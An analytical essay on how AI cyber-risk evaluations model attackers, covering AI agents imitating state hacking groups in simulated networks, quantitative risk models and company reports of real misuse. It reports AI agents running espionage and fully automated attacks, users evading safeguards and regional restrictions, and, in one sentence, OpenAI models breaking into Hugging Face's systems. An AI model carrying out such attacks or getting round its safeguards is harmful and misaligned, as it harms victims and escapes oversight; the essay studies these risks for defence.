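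Balassone and colleagues attribute this convergence to the shared model, the shared tools and the fact that every agent started with no knowledge of the network. That seems right, but it means the experiment itself created much of the similarity. The researchers accept that other models might behave differently. In a preliminary check with different agent software, they obtained precision scores in the same range for APT28 and APT29. The developers of that software are co-authors of the paper, so the check is only partly independent.

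They also argue that AI undermines efforts to identify attackers by their techniques, because anyone with a suitable agent could now pass for a state group. That effect is plausible if many attackers adopt the same agents, but Saha and colleagues show that techniques alone were already a weak way to identify most groups. They found that software was more distinctive, since 73% of the groups in ATT&CK had malware that the catalogue linked to no other group. An agent that uses common tools doesn't reproduce that malware, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would fool an investigator who looked for it.

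### A comparison with an unnamed attacker

None of the 20 runs used an attacker without a profile, so the experiment has no control. The closest substitute is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team. They used the same attacking model, two networks and two defending models, but told the agent only to act as a capable, persistent attacker.

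On the company network, this unnamed attacker took 6 machines from Opus 4.6 and 11 from alias2-mini, both within the named groups' ranges of 2 to 8 and 6 to 12, respectively. On the military network, the unnamed attacker took none from either defender. Naming a group therefore had no obvious effect on how well the agent did.

The comparison is only approximate because the earlier study used an older version of the agent software and had no six-hour limit, so its run against Opus 4.6 on the company network lasted 12 hours. The earlier study also has no matching precision scores, so it is unclear whether an unnamed attacker would have resembled APT29 just as closely.

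The earlier study also suggests that neither network was well suited to revealing differences between groups. With no defender, the attacker took over the company network in about four hours but needed roughly 48 hours, spread over several sessions, for the military one. In a six-hour run, an attacker was therefore likely to succeed on the first and fail on the second, whichever group it imitated. Balassone and colleagues call network layout the deciding factor, because the military network keeps its parts well separated. They may be right, but two networks are too few to distinguish the effect of layout from that of other differences. In one of the earlier military runs, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attributed much of the network's resistance to protections such as strong passwords.

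The number of machines taken is a finer measure than winning or losing, but one run per combination can't show whether a difference is due to the profile or to luck. The run imitating Lazarus took 8 machines and the one imitating Sandworm took 2, but two sessions on the undefended company network in the earlier study also ended with different totals, 6 and 11, partly because some machines crashed in the first. Wins and losses reveal even less about the groups, since each group had only two runs on each network. If a profile had cut the attacker's chance of winning from near certainty to 70%, both runs would still have succeeded about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

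Most of the people who wrote *Synthetic APTs* work for Alias Robotics, which builds the agents and alias2-mini, and another works for the company that supplied the networks. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. A company that sells security agents benefits if readers believe such agents can act like state hackers, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

### Two readings of the result

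One reading of the experiment is that naming a group adds little to a capability test, because a capable agent looks for whatever works on the target network and the group named in its instructions has little effect. Agents with five different profiles all found the improvised method, which fits this reading.

Alternatively, the agents may have done equally well under every name because a prompt is a poor way to imitate a group, and they never behaved much like any of them. An agent that closely imitated APT29, with months to work and a strong preference for staying hidden, might have done better on the military network or worse in a six-hour contest.

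Named and unnamed attackers should get similar results under either reading, so the experiment can't be used to tell the two readings apart. The evidence favours the second, since the agents left out most of what the groups are known to do. The first could also be true, but testing it would require imitations that clearly differ from one another.

The difference between the readings may not matter much to a developer that wants to know the most a model can do, because on this evidence the developer would lose little by leaving out a profile of this kind. It matters more to a company that wants to know whether it would catch APT29. In these runs, the defenders noticed the attackers mostly through conspicuous activity, such as network scans and repeated failed logins. An alarm that catches the imitator this way might miss the real APT29, which is quieter.

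### Pursuing a goal or keeping to a group's record

A stricter approach is to stop the agent from doing anything the group isn't known to do. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2026), in *Bounty Hunter*, describe software that could work this way. They first reviewed earlier research and arrived at four requirements for automated emulation:

- the simulated attacker pursues a goal by itself, without a script, and copes when a step fails;
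- it covers a wide range of tactics, from first contact to final aim;
- testers can adjust its characteristics, such as its skill or stealth, or restrict it to one group's techniques;
- it varies its route when testers repeat an exercise, but can also repeat a route exactly when they want to compare products.

Bounty Hunter chooses actions from a library of more than 1,700, without using a language model. The library includes what the attacker must already know to take each action and what the action would reveal. The tester sets a goal and the software works backwards from it. An action's score is its own reward plus a discounted share of the reward for the best action it would make possible, so scores rise as the attacker approaches the goal. If an action fails, the software picks another way to get the same information.

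The researchers ran one scenario 1,000 times with some randomness in these choices and got 999 different sequences, averaging about 16 actions. When they made the goal ten times as valuable, the average fell to about 5 actions and the number of different sequences fell to 628. The attacker thus takes fewer detours and becomes more predictable when its goal is worth more. Testers can also fix the randomness and replay a sequence exactly, which is much harder with an agent like Opus 4.6. But the tests were easier than those in *Synthetic APTs*, because the researchers switched off the antivirus software and no defender fought back.

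Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues explain that the scoring could also exclude every action that a chosen group isn't known to use, but they didn't test this. Their experiment on adjustable characteristics compared an easily detected attacker with a stealthier one, and their main demonstration let the software pursue its goal using the whole library. Some of the actions came from a record of an APT29 campaign, but the researchers replaced the group's phishing with a different way of gaining access.

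A strict filter would raise precision to 100% if the group's record is accurate. It wouldn't improve recall, because the software could still reach its goal with a handful of the group's techniques. It would also have blocked the improvised method in *Synthetic APTs*, which isn't in any of the profiles. Like a manual emulation plan, the filter works well for comparing two security products, but in a capability test it would hide some of what the model can do.

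## Risk models that add up many kinds of attacker

An uplift trial or an emulation exercise usually represents one kind of attacker, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider all of them. Risk modelling can cover several kinds at once. Modellers describe each kind of attacker, estimate how much harm it causes in a year with and without AI, and express that harm in one unit, usually dollars, so that they can add up the results. The total then includes both many small thefts by amateurs and a rare act of sabotage by a state.

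SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published one of the first detailed attempts in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind of attack, they multiply four factors:

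expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Adding the results for every kind of attack would give the total expected harm. Murray and colleagues instead report nine scenarios separately. They had to define each scenario narrowly to get credible estimates, so the nine cover only part of the world's cyber risk.

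### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI used RAND's operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, for the attackers. Combining these with its lists of targets and methods gave 560 possible scenarios. The researchers kept a few that were realistic, common in the historical record and different from one another, and in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably.

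| Level | Attack | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Deceptive emails that redirect an organisation's payments | Higher (the largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Theft of passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small and medium-sized companies | Higher |
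| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a defence contractor | Lower |

### One scenario without AI

SaferAI published the full working for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The attacker is an OC3 criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million. The group rents its ransomware from a larger criminal organisation, steals a company's data, encrypts its files and demands payment.

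Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimated it from partial data. They assumed that the main ransomware organisations have about 700 affiliates (the groups and individuals who rent their software), and that 200 of these are ten-person groups. About 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80. About 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32, and 29% of the 32 get in by the route the scenario assumes. Their estimate is about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

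They estimated the number of attempts in three ways. Staff time would limit a group to about 150 a year, the record of past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep the group together suggested 400. They gave most weight to staff time and settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

They then used ATT&CK's tactics to divide the attack into steps, and assumed that the attack fails if any step fails. Two steps are practically certain to succeed. The best guesses for the other nine are between 50% and 90%:

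0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

An attempt therefore has a 6.4% chance of success, even though each step has at least a 50% chance. Small improvements also multiply, so if AI raised each of the nine probabilities by a tenth of its value, the overall chance would be about 2.4 times as high.

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The total is about $0.8 million, so the expected harm is:

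10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that these groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all ransomware attackers earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024.

At 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate, however, each group succeeds about 13 times a year, while the historical figures Murray and colleagues collected suggest about 35. The estimate of 350 attempts assumed a 10% success rate, and at 6.4% it would have been nearly 550.

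The OC3 label is also imprecise. RAND's limits apply to a single operation, and this group spends only about five person-days on each attempt, so each attack looks more like OC2.

### How benchmark scores enter the calculation

To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI measured the AI's capability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model has to detect, exploit or patch. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and matched each factor in the scenario to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant.

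SaferAI then asked experts a question of this form: if a given task is the hardest that an AI can reliably do, and the attacker has full use of that AI, what is the chance that this step succeeds? Each expert answered for ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty, making 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. To save effort, SaferAI left out any step that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

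Finally, a computer combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values, then repeated these steps many times. The results form a range of possible answers instead of a single number.

The table shows some figures for the ransomware scenario, with 90% ranges in brackets. The figures in the AI columns come from a language model role-playing as several experts. "Saturated" means the AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

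| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% (25% to 90%) | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000 to $1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000 to $1.5 million) |
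| Expected harm per year | $102 million (no range given) | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The figures in the bottom row aren't comparable, so they don't show that the AI of October 2025 made no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses. The other two are the most common results of the simulation, which tend to be much lower than such a product when the ranges are lopsided. Multiplying the most likely values in the AI columns instead gives about $260 million for the AI of October 2025 and $590 million for saturated AI. Murray and colleagues consider it statistically unsound to combine most likely values this way, so these figures are useful only for seeing that the harm rises.

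The ranges are very wide. With the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for expected harm is nearly 200 times the bottom. That AI is also out of date. The best scores at the time were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The saturated column is probably a better guide to current models, because the strongest ones have now nearly saturated the UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tasks, though those tasks differ from the ones in Cybench and BountyBench.

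### Results across the nine scenarios

Expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, but SaferAI had selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help, which weakens this evidence. The two decreases are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead highly skilled attackers or get in their way. This is possible, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, and removing extreme high values lowers the average even if AI doesn't hinder the attacker.

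Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level or high-level attackers more. Phishing by OC1 amateurs rose the most and OC5 espionage fell, but the levels in between didn't follow a steady trend. This doesn't settle whether AI mainly helps novices or experts, because there is only one scenario each for OC1 and OC5, and the targets and methods change along with the attacker. A fair comparison would give attackers at several levels the same target.

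SaferAI compared the same attacker against targets of different sizes to see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For electricity companies, AI increased the number of attackers targeting large companies relative to small ones, but successful attacks on large companies grew by less.

None of the four factors was the main source of uplift across the scenarios, and the number of attempts was not the largest contributor in any of them. If this is right, it affects how developers should read other evaluations, because a typical uplift trial measures only one of the four factors, whether people succeed at a task. Even a perfect trial of this kind wouldn't show whether the model attracts new attackers or makes each success more damaging.

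### Nine experts and a simulated panel

Human experts estimated AI's effect only for the ransomware scenario. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates.

The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts whose estimates were far from everyone else's had reason to give wide ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability.

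A study like this takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security experts. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, where SaferAI had both sets of estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes little sense, since SaferAI had told them that the more capable AI could do all the easier tasks too.

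If the human experts are closer to the truth, the published figures for the other eight scenarios may be far too low. But there is no real outcome to check either panel's estimates against, so agreement between them would show only that they reason alike. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which defences to improve first. Even that may be optimistic for comparisons between scenarios, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges affected the totals so much.

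### Google DeepMind's search for the costly phases

Google DeepMind had published a related framework in March 2025 that focuses on the resources an attacker needs instead of the chance of success. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the resources needed for stages of an attack that used to take a lot of time or skill. (The lead author is not the Rodriguez who analysed the laboratory trial.) These demands have kept many complex attacks out of reach of all but well-resourced groups.

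The researchers started with records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and Google's records of other intrusions. From these, they selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. SaferAI later used this list as a starting point for its own scenarios.

To find the costly phases, ten of Google's security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign discovered in 2020. They assumed the attacker was a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

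Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. An AI that greatly reduced the resources needed for either phase would therefore matter more than one that was equally good at a phase that already took few resources.

These results depend more on the imagined attacker than the framework's broad coverage suggests. SaferAI estimates that a Russian cybercrime specialist earns about $30,000 a year. For a group paying that salary, a month of saved work is worth about a seventeenth as much, and anything it has to buy takes up a larger share of its budget. For a state with a stock of ready-made tools, preparation might not be a bottleneck at all.

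Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11 of them, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection and similar tasks (a 40% success rate) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

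That conclusion is out of date. The model had only 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, and later work by the UK AI Security Institute showed how much models gain from larger budgets. Models have also improved greatly since March 2025. The cost survey should stay accurate for longer because it describes attacks without AI, although AI may already have eased some of the old bottlenecks.

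The framework can also be used to plan emulation exercises. A red team would start with a named group's recorded habits, then change the group's behaviour in the phases where attackers have tried to use AI and tests suggest large savings. Rodriguez and colleagues use APT42, an Iranian state-sponsored espionage group, as their example. The approach is a sensible answer to the complaint that emulation plans only look backwards, because testers depart from the record where they have evidence for doing so. But the researchers don't report an exercise that used such a plan, so it isn't clear whether it would reveal weaknesses that an ordinary plan would miss.

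### How far to trust the totals

An obvious objection to SaferAI's method is that the number of attackers is a guess. In the ransomware scenario, increasing it from 1 group to 40 raises the expected harm from about $10 million to $400 million a year if the other factors stay the same. Murray and colleagues reply that they give wide ranges and ask specialists to review the figures because attackers don't publish such information and victims often hide it. They also tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities he was checking, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and didn't include any counts of attackers.

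Their better reply is that a published guess lets critics say exactly where they disagree. A safety policy that focuses on novices also involves a guess about how many dangerous novices there are, but nobody can check it because the policy doesn't give a number.

The guess is hardest to defend for attacks that have rarely or never happened. If nobody has yet attempted an attack, the harm without AI is zero, and multiplying zero gives no useful estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper that applies their method to both cyber and biological risk, concludes that the biological evidence is too thin to support a quantitative floor. Adding up many kinds of attacker is therefore not yet a workable alternative to choosing one for biological weapons.

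Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to the factors. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, yet its largest increase was in phishing. For ransom negotiations, it used Cybench, partly because the cryptography tasks might indicate how well a group encrypts its victims' files. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 paper that makes a similar calculation, explicitly avoids proposing a universal conversion from scores to real-world harm.

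Murray and colleagues agree that controlled uplift trials would be better evidence. But nobody could run a realistic one with OC5 attackers, and trials measure only models that already exist, while benchmarks let experts make estimates for future models. SaferAI hopes to record predictions before other researchers run cyber uplift trials. Comparing those predictions with the trial results would be a much stronger test than comparing two panels. SaferAI also predicts a substantial increase in this type of ransomware attack per group once models saturate BountyBench. Companies that track attacks should be able to see an increase of that size, though they may struggle to show that AI caused it.

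Some simplifications raise the estimates. SaferAI assumes that every attacker can use the AI without safeguards and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that people still get around the safeguards of leading models, and say they could add a factor for access later. They defend the second by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Other choices lower the estimates, including the simulated experts' caution and the preference for familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues expected entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. About seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. None of the nine scenarios could have included this incident, though one incident doesn't refute their prediction.

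Adding up scenarios can also hide a rare, severe one. Suppose one kind of attack causes $100 million of damage every year, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion. Their expected harm is the same, but a government would probably prepare for them very differently. Averages can depend heavily on a single case. In Google DeepMind's survey, the final phase of an attack cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 with SolarWinds excluded.

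Murray and colleagues accept this objection and recommend modelling extreme events separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. Their current method can't estimate this, because its ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, not how much worse a disastrous year would be than an ordinary one. A developer that uses such a model should therefore look at each scenario as well as the total, and set a separate limit for the attacks where a wrong estimate would be most harmful.

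## What recorded misuse shows about attackers

The attackers in evaluations and risk models are mostly imaginary. Some AI companies publish accounts of what real people did when they were caught misusing the companies' models. These accounts are a rough check on whether evaluators have imagined the right attackers.

### Four hacking operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers four of the cyber operations. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has caught misusing AI.

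| Attacker | Signs of earlier skill | What AI contributed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29 | Automated much of the operation, including changes to malware that security products had detected | Targeted more than 20 organisations and stole email from at least eight |
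| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | The group was already known for large data thefts | Did nearly all the work in one theft that affected more than 40 companies in 34 hours | Stole more than a terabyte from one technology provider |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | One student had interned at a security company | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations and took personal data from at least two |
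| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic gives none | Helped exploit a previously undocumented flaw and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

The students are the closest match to an attacker in a company's policy, since Magic's policy describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. But they worked in a team with shared tools, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so they could probably already do more than the label "undergraduate" suggests.

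If GTG-20006 has been correctly linked to APT29, the group that defenders have emulated for years now uses AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognises it. An emulation plan based on the group's older record would not include this, and the AI imitations of APT29 in simulated networks used no custom malware at all.

The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' keys. Because someone else paid for the computing, these attackers didn't need the wealth that evaluators often infer from a large computing budget. A profile that limits an attacker to $1,000 may therefore greatly understate how many attempts that person can make.

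### From faster work to automated attacks

Google's reports describe a rapid change during 2026. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The September edition described an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to build a system that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

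In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out without a human at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system found and exploited weaknesses in widely used software. Its targets included French media, entertainment and education websites.

This goes further than the cases in Anthropic's report, where people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. In an attack like the one in November, the attacker's hacking skill matters mainly when setting up the system. Google expects more such attacks, partly because of the "low barrier to entry".

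Many people can evidently get a model to produce something that looks like an attack, but far fewer can get one that works. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

### Can small groups now operate like states?

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. It argues that the hacktivist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian group all ran campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. SecurityWeek's headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, makes a similar claim, but the comparison with states is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from Google.

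The hacktivist case is the best evidence for this claim because one person broke into at least 14 organisations and combined the stolen data with tens of millions of older records. But Anthropic doesn't describe what the hacktivist could do before using Claude. It also has no comparison group, so its estimate of the staff such a campaign would once have needed is its investigators' judgment.

Other cases are weaker evidence because the attackers were already capable. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw, but according to The Next Web, Google said the group had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, described an attacker who reached a scale "typically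 associated with nation-state campaigns", but Anthropic suspected that the attacker was state-sponsored.

The criminals were "state-level" in speed and in the number of victims they could handle at once, but they were much less careful than states. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server and several access credentials, while GTG-20006 monitored whether anyone had detected its tools and broke into suppliers to reach particular officials. AI seems to have narrowed the gap between criminals and states more in labour than in patience and discipline. States are using AI too, so their abilities have also grown.

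Anthropic argues that criminal and state attackers now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication. If so, schemes like Zhang's leave out the attribute that best separates the two. But the difference in care suggests that Anthropic overstates the point.

Even if the claim is only partly true, it is a problem for fixed attacker profiles. RAND's levels and Zhang's organisational tiers both count people, so someone directing a dozen AI agents still counts as one person. An evaluator could therefore describe the attacker accurately but rely on outdated assumptions about what one person can do.

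The baseline for measuring uplift also changes, since attackers now have last year's models, free software for running AI attacks and, in some cases, stolen keys. A comparison with internet search alone may therefore overstate what a new model adds.

### Scoring attackers after the fact

Anthropic has also developed a way to score attackers once it has caught them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK techniques and gave it an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100:

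ARiES = the actor's threat profile + the model's contribution to the harm + the observed or potential impact

SaferAI's risk model multiplies its factors, but Guru and colleagues add theirs because they want to know which cases deserve attention. In their example, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplication would give a score of zero even though the AI model helped create something dangerous. Addition also lets working malware score highly before anyone has used it. The score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

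A single total loses some of the detail that Zhang's separate ratings preserve. For example, an expert who received little help and a beginner who received a lot could have the same total, although evaluators would need different tests to represent them.

Most surprisingly, technical skill was a weak guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the score with skill removed, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques an actor used was an equally weak guide.

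This may be a weaker argument against describing attackers by their skill than it looks, for two reasons. First, the rest of the score includes the model's contribution, and skilled attackers may need less help, so they could still be the most dangerous overall. Second, the choice of accounts may weaken the correlation. If Anthropic mostly notices people who are skilled or doing something blatantly harmful, the data will be missing harmless beginners, and the remaining beginners will look unusually dangerous.

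Using Claude to move through a network after breaking in was a better predictor of a high score. The 54 actors who did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 actors. This is partly circular, because the scoring gives such activities especially high weight.

The state-sponsored attacker from November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, but used 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. The case was unusual because an AI agent chose and connected the steps by itself, which ATT&CK has no category for. A profile listing only techniques would have made this attacker look ordinary.

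The share of actors with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably over-represents heavy Claude users.

### The biology cases involved scientists

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved working scientists, several in state-supported research, whereas most developers' policies on biological weapons include an attacker with little expertise. Anthropic doesn't claim the scientists intended any harm. It published the cases because the research could help prevent disease or cause it, and because the users had hidden their locations to get around its regional restrictions.

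Claude's contribution varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models limited this work to weaker ones, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. In two of the cases, the safeguards let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was intended, because it built the safeguards to stop novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were studying new compounds.

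The safeguards may have worked as planned but been aimed at a different kind of user from the scientists Anthropic found. These scientists are closer to the expert-backed teams in Anthropic's higher threshold, which no published uplift trial represents. But the cases don't show that novices are a minor threat, because novices might be using other companies' models, or might give up after a refusal and never attract an investigation.

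These cases also show that attackers are hard to identify from their requests. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, because a capable attacker would hide the purpose. Some users may not know the purpose themselves. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so profiling individual researchers would have revealed little about the programme.

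Anthropic also gives a rare indication of how common such work is. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Who is missing from the record

A developer sees mainly what people do with its own models. When Claude refused certain requests from the scientists, one platform sent those requests to a competitor's model, where Anthropic could no longer track them. Google sees more because, according to CyberInsider, its reports also draw on investigations by its security company Mandiant, which responds to break-ins regardless of which model the attacker used. But Mandiant sees only break-ins that somebody noticed, and a person who plans an attack with an open-weight model on a private computer may leave no record with any company.

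Careless attackers are probably overrepresented in recorded misuse. Otto reports that the automated tools in Google's November case favoured speed over stealth and left obvious traces. A slower attacker who split the work into innocent-looking pieces would be much harder to catch. The biology cases are also skewed towards people who evaded regional restrictions, since this gave Anthropic a clear reason to ban them. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country could have escaped notice.

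Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its case studies are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Counting the state groups, criminals and hacktivists in its report would therefore reveal little about their true proportions.

Attribution is also uncertain. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic promises to identify the people behind an operation only "where the evidence allows". Google described the hackers in its November case as Russian-speaking because of comments in their code, but didn't name a group or a state. Such comments are fairly weak evidence, since an attacker can copy code or plant a false clue. News reports also differ on who carried out September's six-hour theft. SecurityWeek links it to the group TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*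 mention only a financially motivated attacker.

Even counting attackers is difficult. Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, but one account in the biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. Conversely, the operator of another banned platform returned within days under new identities.

Recorded misuse also lags behind the newest models, so it can't show what attackers would do with them. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That may be because their safeguards work. Some attackers do want better models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, without success.

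Recorded misuse is therefore much more useful for deciding which attacker profiles to include than for deciding which to exclude. One well-documented case is enough to show that a lone hacktivist can run a large campaign on stolen computing resources, so a developer would need a good reason to ignore that possibility. The absence of a kind of attacker from the record is only weak evidence for excluding it, because such attackers may have avoided detection, used another model or not started yet. Published cases also can't show how many attackers of each kind there are, which risk models require.

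The cases can also correct details in an existing profile, such as how long an attack takes. Several ShinyHunters thefts took only hours, so a one-week limit would have been more than enough. The cases are less useful for measuring uplift, because investigators can see what an attacker did with a model but not what the same attacker would have done without it.

### Attackers who have not appeared yet

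Terrorists already use AI, though mostly for familiar purposes. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram uses AI in both combat and daily operations. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* begins with a teenager arrested in Montreal, whom police suspect of using AI in the possible planning of a school attack. Evaluations would need very different profiles for an armed group with thousands of members and a single teenager. Neither case involves the chemical and biological weapons that dominate developers' policies. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers should take conventional attacks about as seriously as CBRN attacks.

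Nobody can estimate how often AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks occur by counting past cases, because there are too few. A quiet period is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose that such attacks happened at random at a steady rate of 0.75 a year. The chance of seeing none in four years would still be about 5%:

e^(−0.75 × 4) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

Four years without an attack would be strong evidence only against rates above about three attacks every four years. The rate is also unlikely to stay steady while models are improving so quickly.

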